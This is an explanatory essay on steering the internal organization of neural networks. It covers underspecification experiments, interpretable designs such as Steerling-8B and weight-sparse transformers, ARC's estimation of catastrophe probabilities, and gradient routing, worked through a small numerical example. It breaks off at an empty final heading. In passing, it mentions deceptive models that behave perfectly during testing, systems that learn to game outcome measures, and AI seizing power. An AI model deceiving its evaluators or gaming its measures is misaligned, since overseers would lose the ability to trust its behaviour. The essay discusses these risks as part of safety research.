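# Controlling the Internal Organization of Neural Networks as an Alternative to Black-Box Training

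## What black-box training leaves uncontrolled

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers rather than on handwritten instructions. Engineers find those numbers by training, in which they show the network examples, score its outputs and adjust the numbers to improve the scores. In black-box training, the usual kind, engineers judge the network only by its outputs and leave its internal workings unsupervised. In white-box design, by contrast, people build a network so that they can read what its parts compute.

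*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method between the two. Ordinary training still finds the computation, but the trainer decides which data changes which part of the network. A trainer could then confine hazardous knowledge to one part and delete it afterwards.

### How training works

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, or weights. Small experimental networks have tens of thousands, and commercial language models have many billions. A forward pass runs an input through the network to get an output. For a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

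The loss is a number that measures how far the output falls from the wanted one. Language models usually train on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it drops to about 0.11. The gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step the other way, over and over, on successive batches of data:

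$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Measuring the effect of each parameter separately would take far too long. Backpropagation gets the whole gradient in one backward sweep, starting from the loss and applying the chain rule of calculus at every intermediate value v:

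$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_{u} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The sum is over the values u that the network computes directly from v. Gradient routing changes this backward pass but not the forward pass.

After a long first phase of training, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the network, which means continuing the same process on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed correct answer with a reward for what the network does.

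Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. The attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately through a wide layer of simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. Nothing in this design reserves a head or neuron for a particular subject. If adjusting a weight in an early block and adjusting one in a late block would both lower the loss on a sentence about viruses, training changes both.

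### Many programs with the same score

Many different parameter settings can reach an equally low loss, so the training data do not single out one solution. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem, called underspecification, and notes that the solutions that fit the data may compute their answers in different ways and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

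In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to read a string of parentheses and answer yes or no. Two rules could produce the right answers. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((()". The counting rule accepts "())(" because it has two of each, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first three characters include two closing parentheses and only one opening one.

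The training set contained only strings on which the rules agree, and all 270 networks learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts and faulty nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three of these rejected them all. Another 18 judged the strings by the first character alone. That shortcut would have failed on the training data, so these networks must also have contained a better procedure that no longer determined their answers on unfamiliar strings. The remaining networks followed neither rule exactly.

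Some of this variation had identifiable causes. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had a single layer and none had two. Weight decay, a routine setting that keeps parameters small, made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting but one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting, which is hard to explain as a general bias toward the simpler rule. The rest of the variation was chance. When Li and colleagues changed only the random starting weights, or only the order of the examples, accuracy on the disputed strings sometimes moved by more than 90 percentage points.

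Training loss does not show which rule a network has learned. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied networks whose training data fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about sentence structure. Loss and accuracy on familiar data were consistent across runs. On new sentences, however, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two throughout training.

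The experimenters in both studies introduced the ambiguity on purpose, and the parentheses networks had at most about 153,000 parameters. A large and varied body of text rules out many programs that a narrow dataset would allow, and Li and colleagues say that scale reduces the influence of chance but doesn't eliminate it. So the experiments show that a network can score well despite learning the wrong rule, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial models.

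Two networks can also differ internally even when they give the same output for every input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which had the same architecture but random starting weights, to copy the picture by gradient descent, and it did so almost perfectly.

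In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and varying a single weight could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy was symmetric only at its output, and varying any one weight just distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization fractured, because disconnected pieces handle what should be one concept, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. Removing a capability from a finished network organized this way would be very hard, because a deletion would miss some of the pieces and damage whatever shares machinery with the others.

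It is unclear how far the skull example generalizes. It is a toy example, and the bred network is tidy because human visitors bred it without a fixed target. That process has no established counterpart for language models. Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials, and chickens, ducks and geese incorrectly in three out of three. The model might have separate procedures for adding stationery and poultry, but a single unreliable procedure would also explain these results.

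### Structure that nobody chose

*Gradient Routing*, a blog post accompanying the paper of the same name that introduced the method, says that neural networks need not be "random-seeming programs which happen to generalize well". The phrase is unfair in one respect as a description of today's networks, because interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, keep finding order there.

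Neural networks are "only kind of a black box", as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put it in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list several things researchers have found inside them: a circuit that works out which person in a sentence is the indirect object, patterns of activity that correspond to particular individuals, emotions and programming concepts, and structures that seem to carry out mathematical operations. Researchers can sometimes watch such structure form during training. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The network reached 99% accuracy on its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands more steps and reached 99% only at around step 79,000.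 Highly regular patterns had been forming among the neurons before this apparently sudden jump, and the generalization came with an orderly internal procedure.

These findings do not fully describe how networks are organized internally, however. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that learned programs will often look like ensembles of partial programs and rules of thumb, and Sheppard and colleagues still describe the representations inside networks as largely opaque. A popular hypothesis holds that networks represent each feature as a direction in their internal activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) collects support for it in particular cases, along with exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It cautions that evidence about one feature does not justify the same claim about another.

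Even a clear pattern may not do the job it appears to do. Li and colleagues searched their two-layer and three-layer networks for attention heads that track where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. The presence of such a head on familiar strings predicted with 96% accuracy that a network would lean toward the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Yet when the researchers flattened the attention patterns, networks with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely than before, so the heads had been hindering it. Flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar data would have suggested that attention patterns hardly mattered.

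"Random-seeming" is accurate only as a description of where capabilities end up in the network. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", because developers set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict. Developers don't choose which heads will handle parentheses, or whether a capability will sit in one place or in twenty, so researchers have to examine the network after training to find out.

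### Supervising the inside

Developers already rely heavily on behavioural supervision, which uses labels or rewards to change the training objective. They fine-tune networks on examples of good answers, or reward outputs that human raters prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that these techniques shape the data, which shape the internal structure only indirectly.

Mechanistic supervision uses labels to influence a network's internals during training without changing the objective. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda published in 2025 by two members of the gradient routing team, distinguishes it from behavioural supervision solely by whether the objective changes. Data filtering, which removes unwanted material from the data before training, counts as behavioural because the agenda treats any removal or relabelling of data as a change of objective. Post-hoc unlearning modifies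 a trained model to make it lose a capability. Some unlearning methods act on internals by scrambling the model's representations of the unwanted material, but they do so after the capability has formed and by training toward a new goal.

An analogy in the agenda illustrates why it matters whether the objective changes. The trainer is like a teacher who can catch only some of the cheating in a class. If the teacher punishes the students caught at the midterm, everyone has a reason to cheat less visibly. Waiting until the final exam to introduce measures against cheating creates no such pressure. But a trainer who waits also has less power to shape behaviour, a drawback acknowledged in the agenda.

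The blog post ends with the tentative hope that gradient routing can "perhaps" offer a general, "bittersweet" lesson. White-box design may be impractical, yet people can effectively supervise the high-level organization of a network's capabilities, meaning where in the network those capabilities sit. ("Bittersweet" plays on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods backed by computing power tend to beat hand-built knowledge.) In the paper, Cloud and colleagues are firmer about design, calling manual specification of a network's internals "likely infeasible". They think that if people could control the mechanisms behind a few critical properties, such as hazardous information or the capacity for deception, this might be enough for significant safety guarantees without a full understanding of the network. A module, the set of parameters designated to hold one capability, may be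 as unreadable inside as any other part of the network.

The argument has three premises, and evidence can count against any of them separately.

1. White-box design is impractical. Cloud and colleagues assert this without testing it. A legible network that performed as well as ordinary ones would remove much of the reason to settle for supervised organization, even if gradient routing worked exactly as they hoped.

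2. People can supervise a network's organization at an acceptable cost. The blog post names the failure of this premise as the likeliest way for the whole programme to fail. Its authors worry about the alignment tax, meaning the performance or compute given up in exchange for a safety property. Some capabilities resist separation. When Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and rebuild images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its compressed codes also served to rebuild 5 to 9, which it had never seen.

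3. Supervised organization gives control that matters for safety. A cleanly separated module is of little use if the rest of the network can quickly relearn what the module held, or if a capable model can work out the missing knowledge from the text in front of it. *Selective modularity* raises the latter objection itself. Its authors reply that having to derive harmful information on the spot would make a model less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor, but they also allow that the properties they can induce may turn out not to help.

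## Designing a legible network, and why it may be impractical

### The case for legible models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for white-box design in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objected to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a simpler explanation to it. The explanation has to be wrong for some inputs, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. A prisoner whose parole depends on the model cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in his case.

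Rudin also denied that legible models are generally less accurate. In data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin sees underspecification as an advantage, because if a great many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. She thinks developers should look for that model before they settle for an opaque one.

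That reasoning works best for tables whose columns, such as age, already mean something to people. Rudin also pointed to legible image classifiers, but nobody has found a readable list of rules that can write an essay or debug a program.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends Rudin's complaint to language models. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can show that information about a subject is present, but the network may not use it. Sparse autoencoders break that activity down into a large dictionary of features, and can produce different dictionaries when researchers change the random seed. A model's written reasoning can be plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The paper attributes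 all three problems to ordinary training, which rewards good predictions but gives a network no reason to have parts that an explanation could describe correctly. This argument shows that explanations made after training are not guaranteed to be correct, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong.

Some alignment researchers want to go much further and write the algorithms of intelligence by hand. Learning would still fill in the facts, but people would understand the procedures that build a model of the world, make predictions from it and choose actions. The forum essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* explains why something like this might be necessary. No laboratory test fully reproduces the situation of an AI that really could seize power, so people would have to rely on a theory of how it thinks, and the theory would have to work the first time. The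 essay would require such a theory to let researchers write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, and predict a network's strange failures before observing them. The essay is pessimistic, partly because the same knowledge would help people build more capable systems, probably before it helped anyone align them.

### Routing predictions through named concepts

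The concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a much more modest design:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;f\;} c \xrightarrow{\;g\;} y$$

To identify a bird in a photograph, the network first scores concepts that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second function, often a weighted sum, then predicts the species from those scores alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, with a separate loss for each. A person can see which concept scores led the network to predict a sparrow, or correct a wrong score for wing colour and get a new prediction. In Koh's experiments, this design was about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading arthritis from knee X-rays and a few percentage points less accurate at identifying birds.

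Language needs far more concepts than birds do. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has about 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts, and is far larger than the other legible language models described below. Most of it is a transformer. A concept module takes the residual stream after the last block and rewrites it as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus whatever they fail to capture. Finally, the output layer converts the sum into a logit for each candidate token, which is the token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Because this last step is linear, the logit of a token y splits exactly:

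$$\ell_y = \sum_{c} \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no named concept accounts for. A user could see how much a concept for state elections raised the logit of "ballot" and predict how far the logit would fall if they turned the concept down.

Guide Labs automated the labelling because nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into the 33,000 concepts. The company then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

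Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Guide Labs' earlier release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), less precisely described the model as "within range" of others trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. Neither comparison isolates how much legibility reduces performance, because the models differ in many other ways. Steerling-8B's smaller amount of training probably explains some of the gap.

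In a better test, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of compute. The module imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These are a company's results for its own product, and the largest commercial models use far more compute than any it tested. Still, they are the best evidence so far that a network can be made partly legible with only a small penalty.

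This legibility is limited. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The transformer that selects the active concepts is as opaque as any other, so a user can learn that the state-elections concept favoured "ballot" but not why the transformer activated that concept.

Concept labels can also mislead users, because a concept can encode more than its label describes. This problem is known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Turning it down would have exactly the predicted effect on the logit, but the user would still misunderstand what had changed. The concepts do affect the logit, because their contributions are terms in the sum that produces it. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, is therefore mistaken about this final step when it objects that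 training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

Even an accurate breakdown of a wrong answer may not help anyone fix it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested concept steering in Steerling-8B and techniques for the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors".

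Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, make the vocabulary legible. The network gives each word 16 fixed vectors, called senses, that do not depend on context. To predict what comes after position i, it adds up the senses of all the words so far, with weights that do depend on context:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{k=1}^{16} \alpha_{kij}\, s_k(x_j)$$

In this formula s_k(x_j) is the k-th sense of the word x_j, and the weight α is never negative. A sense therefore favours the same continuations wherever its word appears, though the strength varies. A person can list those continuations, and can edit the sense once to change its effect everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues reduced gender bias in the model's choice of pronouns by turning down one sense of words such as "nurse". Their model needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of an ordinary transformer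 with 124 million, an increase of about 37%. However, a transformer computes the weights α, and nobody can tell why they take the values they do. As in Steerling-8B, the last step is legible, but a black box still does the hardest part of the computation.

### Making the connections sparse

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make the inside of a network legible as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the number allowed, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They did not specify what any neuron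 should represent, but they hoped that with so few connections, the network could not spread a concept across many neurons.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. When they froze only the circuit instead, performance on the task collapsed.

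One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

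Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second attention head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that, because the average shrinks as the text grows longer, a long enough nested list would make the model close only one bracket. It did, and the same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. They had used a mechanism to find a strange failure, which is the kind of evidence that *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* calls for, although on a very small scale.

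Later work suggests that single weights can be legible too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison.

But even though Gao and colleagues had picked tasks that looked simple, each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit also had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and minor components that the researchers left out of their explanation added another 1,217. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

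### Performance and the bitter lesson

The argument that white-box design is impractical usually starts with *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and repeatedly found that researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then a more general method with much more computing power overtook it. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how humans understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, and that researchers should build only the methods that can discover that complexity.

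Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and replaced them with networks trained end to end. The research organization Ought favours systems built from understandable steps, but it says that the structured systems in these fields are now much worse and that nobody knows how to make them competitive.

A defender of white-box design can reply that Sutton's lesson is about hand-built knowledge, and that a legible network need not contain any. Every successful architecture has some structure that people chose. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same weights to every part of an image because their designers knew that an object's identity doesn't depend on its position. Weight sparsity is equally general, since it puts no facts about Python into the network. It also benefits from scale in one respect. When Gao and colleagues widened a sparse model while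 holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The small, constant penalty that Guide Labs reports also counts against the idea that any constraint imposed for legibility must become a greater handicap with scale.

The reply succeeds against the bitter lesson as a general law, but deep legibility still takes an enormous amount of compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could remove some of this waste, such as the many neurons that stop doing anything during training. But AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will probably never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of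 nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable.

The researchers don't propose to replace commercial models. They would like to build a series of legible models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and look for circuits that larger models might share. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the sparse and ordinary models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, worked less well. These preliminary results use a legible network to study a black box, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for the black box.

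### Too many concepts to name

Writing a program by hand works well for a task like division modulo 97, which requires no knowledge of the world. A programmer can write it in a line or two of code, whereas Sheppard and colleagues' transformer learned it only after very long training. But a program that can recognize household objects or answer questions about landlords needs an enormous number of facts. The Cyc project began entering common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984 and never produced a system that rivals today's trained models. If the program instead learns the facts from data, it ends up with a vast store of entries that nobody has named, and these are hard to read however clean the surrounding code is.

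Guide Labs' automated labelling is the best available answer to this objection, because it shows that a company can name tens of thousands of concepts and attach them to a trillion tokens without large numbers of human annotators. But tens of thousands may not be enough. Gao and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders typically have millions of units. The concepts in Steerling-8B also range from broad themes such as sports to particular techniques in machine learning, and a capability that matters for safety might depend on an unnamed combination of concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed list can capture everything in a text, so their design leaves room for unnamed content, but an unexpected capability could be hidden in that unnamed part.

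Some of what a network does may be impossible to capture with any list of concepts. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable language models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", though nobody knows whether this is true.

A defender of legible designs could reasonably argue that people need names only for the few things they worry about. But that would mean giving up the goal of a network that people can read throughout. The remaining proposal is close to gradient routing, the method proposed by Cloud and colleagues.

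### Parts that stop doing their stated job

Even a network with a legible plan may not follow it after training. Ought illustrates this with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human data or hard-coded rules. MuZero has three networks. The representation network turns observations into an internal state, the dynamics network predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the prediction network estimates a state's value and the probabilities for the next action.

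Training adjusts all three networks together so that their combined output is consistent and leads to high rewards. It doesn't require an internal state to correspond to a position that a chess player would recognize, even though the dynamics network is nominally a model of the game. If another encoding gives better moves, training will move toward it, and the dynamics network will transform that encoding instead. Ought describes the result as a few functions that are useful when chained together.

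The same thing can happen to any system that starts out with meaningful parts. When developers use backpropagation to improve the whole system's score, the adjustments can change what the parts do. Concept leakage is an example, since a concept variable that carries extra information may improve the final prediction. However, Ought's example is an argument about what training guarantees, not a measurement of what MuZero learned, so the dynamics network could still represent the board in a recognizable way.

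Ought proposes training the parts separately. To answer a research question, one network could turn the question into a search query, another could pick out the relevant passages, and a third could summarize them. Each would learn from human demonstrations of its own task, rather than from an overall score that could reward it for departing from its role. But developers would still have a reason to train the parts together, because, as Ought concedes, on any single measure "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training".

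Ought hopes that developers will resist the temptation, because tasks such as long-range forecasting have no outcomes to train on, and because a system that optimizes an outcome measure may learn to game it. A commenter on Ought's essay doubted that these reasons would be enough and suggested a commercial reason to keep parts separate. A company that makes robot arms could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many other products could share the cost of training both. The parts would then need a common way of representing objects, which one company could not freely change to suit its own product.

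Gradient routing has the same problem because it also trains the whole network at once, and it has drawbacks of its own. A developer who sends all the virology examples to one module cannot assume that the module contains only virology. They have to switch the module off and see what the network can no longer do.

The claim that white-box design is impractical is fairly strong for fully legible networks, at least with the methods of 2026. It is much weaker for partly legible networks, where Steerling-8B suggests that the drawbacks may be modest.

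### Estimating behaviour without reading the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, agrees that large networks are too complicated for people to understand fully, but does not think people need to. It wants an algorithm that can use a network's internal structure to work out how often the network will do something terrible.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* imagines a detector C that returns 1 if an output of the model M is catastrophic and 0 if it is harmless. For inputs x from a distribution D, the probability of catastrophe is

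$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

and developers would train the model to make this number as small as possible. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes. But if a catastrophe occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs, developers would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see one.

Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, about a million runs are enough to estimate each one, and multiplying the three estimates gives 10⁻¹⁸. This takes about three million runs in total, while estimating the same probability from the detector's output alone would take about 10¹⁸.

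Real networks will have much messier structure. ARC therefore pictures the explanation as a text in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, that an estimating algorithm takes as input. The organization's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that every network has an explanation of manageable length that lets such an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of

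$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[M(x)]}{N}$$

and the algorithm has to match this in about the time that N runs would take. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it at 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural reason to change its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, this estimate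 is far too low, and it will stay that way until somebody supplies an explanation. ARC accepts this because a deceptive model might behave perfectly on every input that its developers try.

ARC has achieved this for one simple kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Its method starts from a statistical description of all the inputs together and works out how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, which include the mean of each neuron, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders makes the estimate of the expected output more accurate but takes longer.

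Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, although the proof assumes polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did for the same accuracy. The advantage was larger for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in N, where N is the number of samples. With about the same arithmetic as sampling, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error under 30%.

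The method does not yet work for trained networks, and even on random networks it is often slower than sampling in practice because ARC has not optimized it for real hardware. It relies on activity staying close to a normal distribution, but training can make particular higher-order departures from it important. ARC hopes to keep an explanation of which departures matter and update it at each training step. If producing the explanation took as long as training, the alignment tax would be 100%, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe.

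One reason to record a network's structure during training is that it may be impossible to find afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, according to an ARC researcher's overview of ARC's work. Recording the structure as it forms would avoid this problem. But according to the same overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into a useful explanation. The other gaps it lists include how to handle real-world inputs and how to specify mathematically what counts as good behaviour.

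In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks is less likely than not, is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. He notes that nobody can currently predict, without running GPT-5.6, how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

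## Directing where a network learns by masking gradients

Developers using gradient routing label some of the training data and decide which part of the network those data may change. They don't have to interpret the network or explain it formally. Alex Turner, who supervised the research, said of unwanted learning in a 2024 talk titled *Gradient Routing*, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

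### One step of training

Suppose developers want a language model to store what it learns about trees in a few chosen neurons. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The developers label tokens such as "tree" and "forest" and give them a mask, which is a list of multipliers, one for each neuron in a layer. The chosen neurons get a 1 and the others get a 0.
2. The whole network makes its prediction in an ordinary forward pass.
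3. The training program computes the loss in the usual way.
4. During the backward pass, the program multiplies the gradient at each neuron by that neuron's multiplier.
5. The program updates the parameters with whatever gradient remains.

A token without a label gets a mask of all ones, so it can change the whole network. Labels can also apply to entire documents or to images of a certain kind.

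*Gradient Routing* defines the method more generally by adding one factor to the chain rule:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

α is a weight that the developers choose for the connection from v to u when the network trains on example i, and the tildes mark the altered gradients. If every α is 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and one between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative α reverses the gradient, so the parameters behind that connection move toward a worse prediction. In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask only a few layers and use one mask for each category of data, which makes the extra computation negligible.

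The mask itself takes one line of code:

$$\text{output} = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \operatorname{sg}(a)$$

In this formula, a is the list of a layer's activations, m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The stop-gradient operator sg, which programmers call "detach", leaves a value unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The two terms add up to a, so the mask doesn't change the result of the forward pass. In the backward pass, only the first term has a gradient, and that gradient is multiplied by m.

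### A layer of two units

A network with five weights is enough to show which ones change. An early weight u scales the input z, two units with weights w₁ and w₂ process the result, and the output y combines them with weights v₁ and v₂:

$$x = uz, \qquad a_1 = w_1 x, \qquad a_2 = w_2 x, \qquad y = v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2$$

Let z = 1, u = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −0.5. Then x is 2, the activations are 2 and 6, and the output is −1. If the correct output is −2 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to y is 1.

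The developers want this example to change only the first unit, so they apply the mask (1, 0) to the activations. The prediction is still −1, but some of the gradients change. The last column of the table gives the gradients they would get if they instead masked the second unit's parameters directly.

| Weight | Ordinary gradient | Mask on activations | Mask on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (before the layer) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
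| w₁ (into unit 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₂ (into unit 2) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ (out of unit 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| v₂ (out of unit 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ falls from 1 to 0.8 and w₂ stays at 3, as the developers intended. But the activation mask has two side effects.

First, v₂ still changes. The mask stops the gradient from flowing back into the second unit, but v₂ comes after the mask and gets its full gradient. The example therefore still affects how the network uses a unit the developers meant to protect.

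Second, u moves in the wrong direction, even though the developers never meant to restrict it. Its ordinary gradient is −0.5, the sum of 1 through the first unit and −1.5 through the second. The mask removes the second term, so training lowers u when it should raise it. Lowering u alone would bring the output closer to zero and further from the correct answer.

A parameter mask avoids both problems. The program computes every gradient normally, then sets those for w₂ and v₂ to zero before it updates the weights. The first unit and u get the same gradients as they would in ordinary training.

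The second side effect matters a lot in a transformer, where many layers come before the masked one. *Selective modularity* explains that if developers block the gradient at the output of an MLP, the updates to earlier parameters don't account for their effects through that MLP. A parameter mask only limits which weights change. According to the agenda, using parameter masks made it possible to apply routing to more layers with less damage to the model's performance.

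### Expand, Route, Ablate

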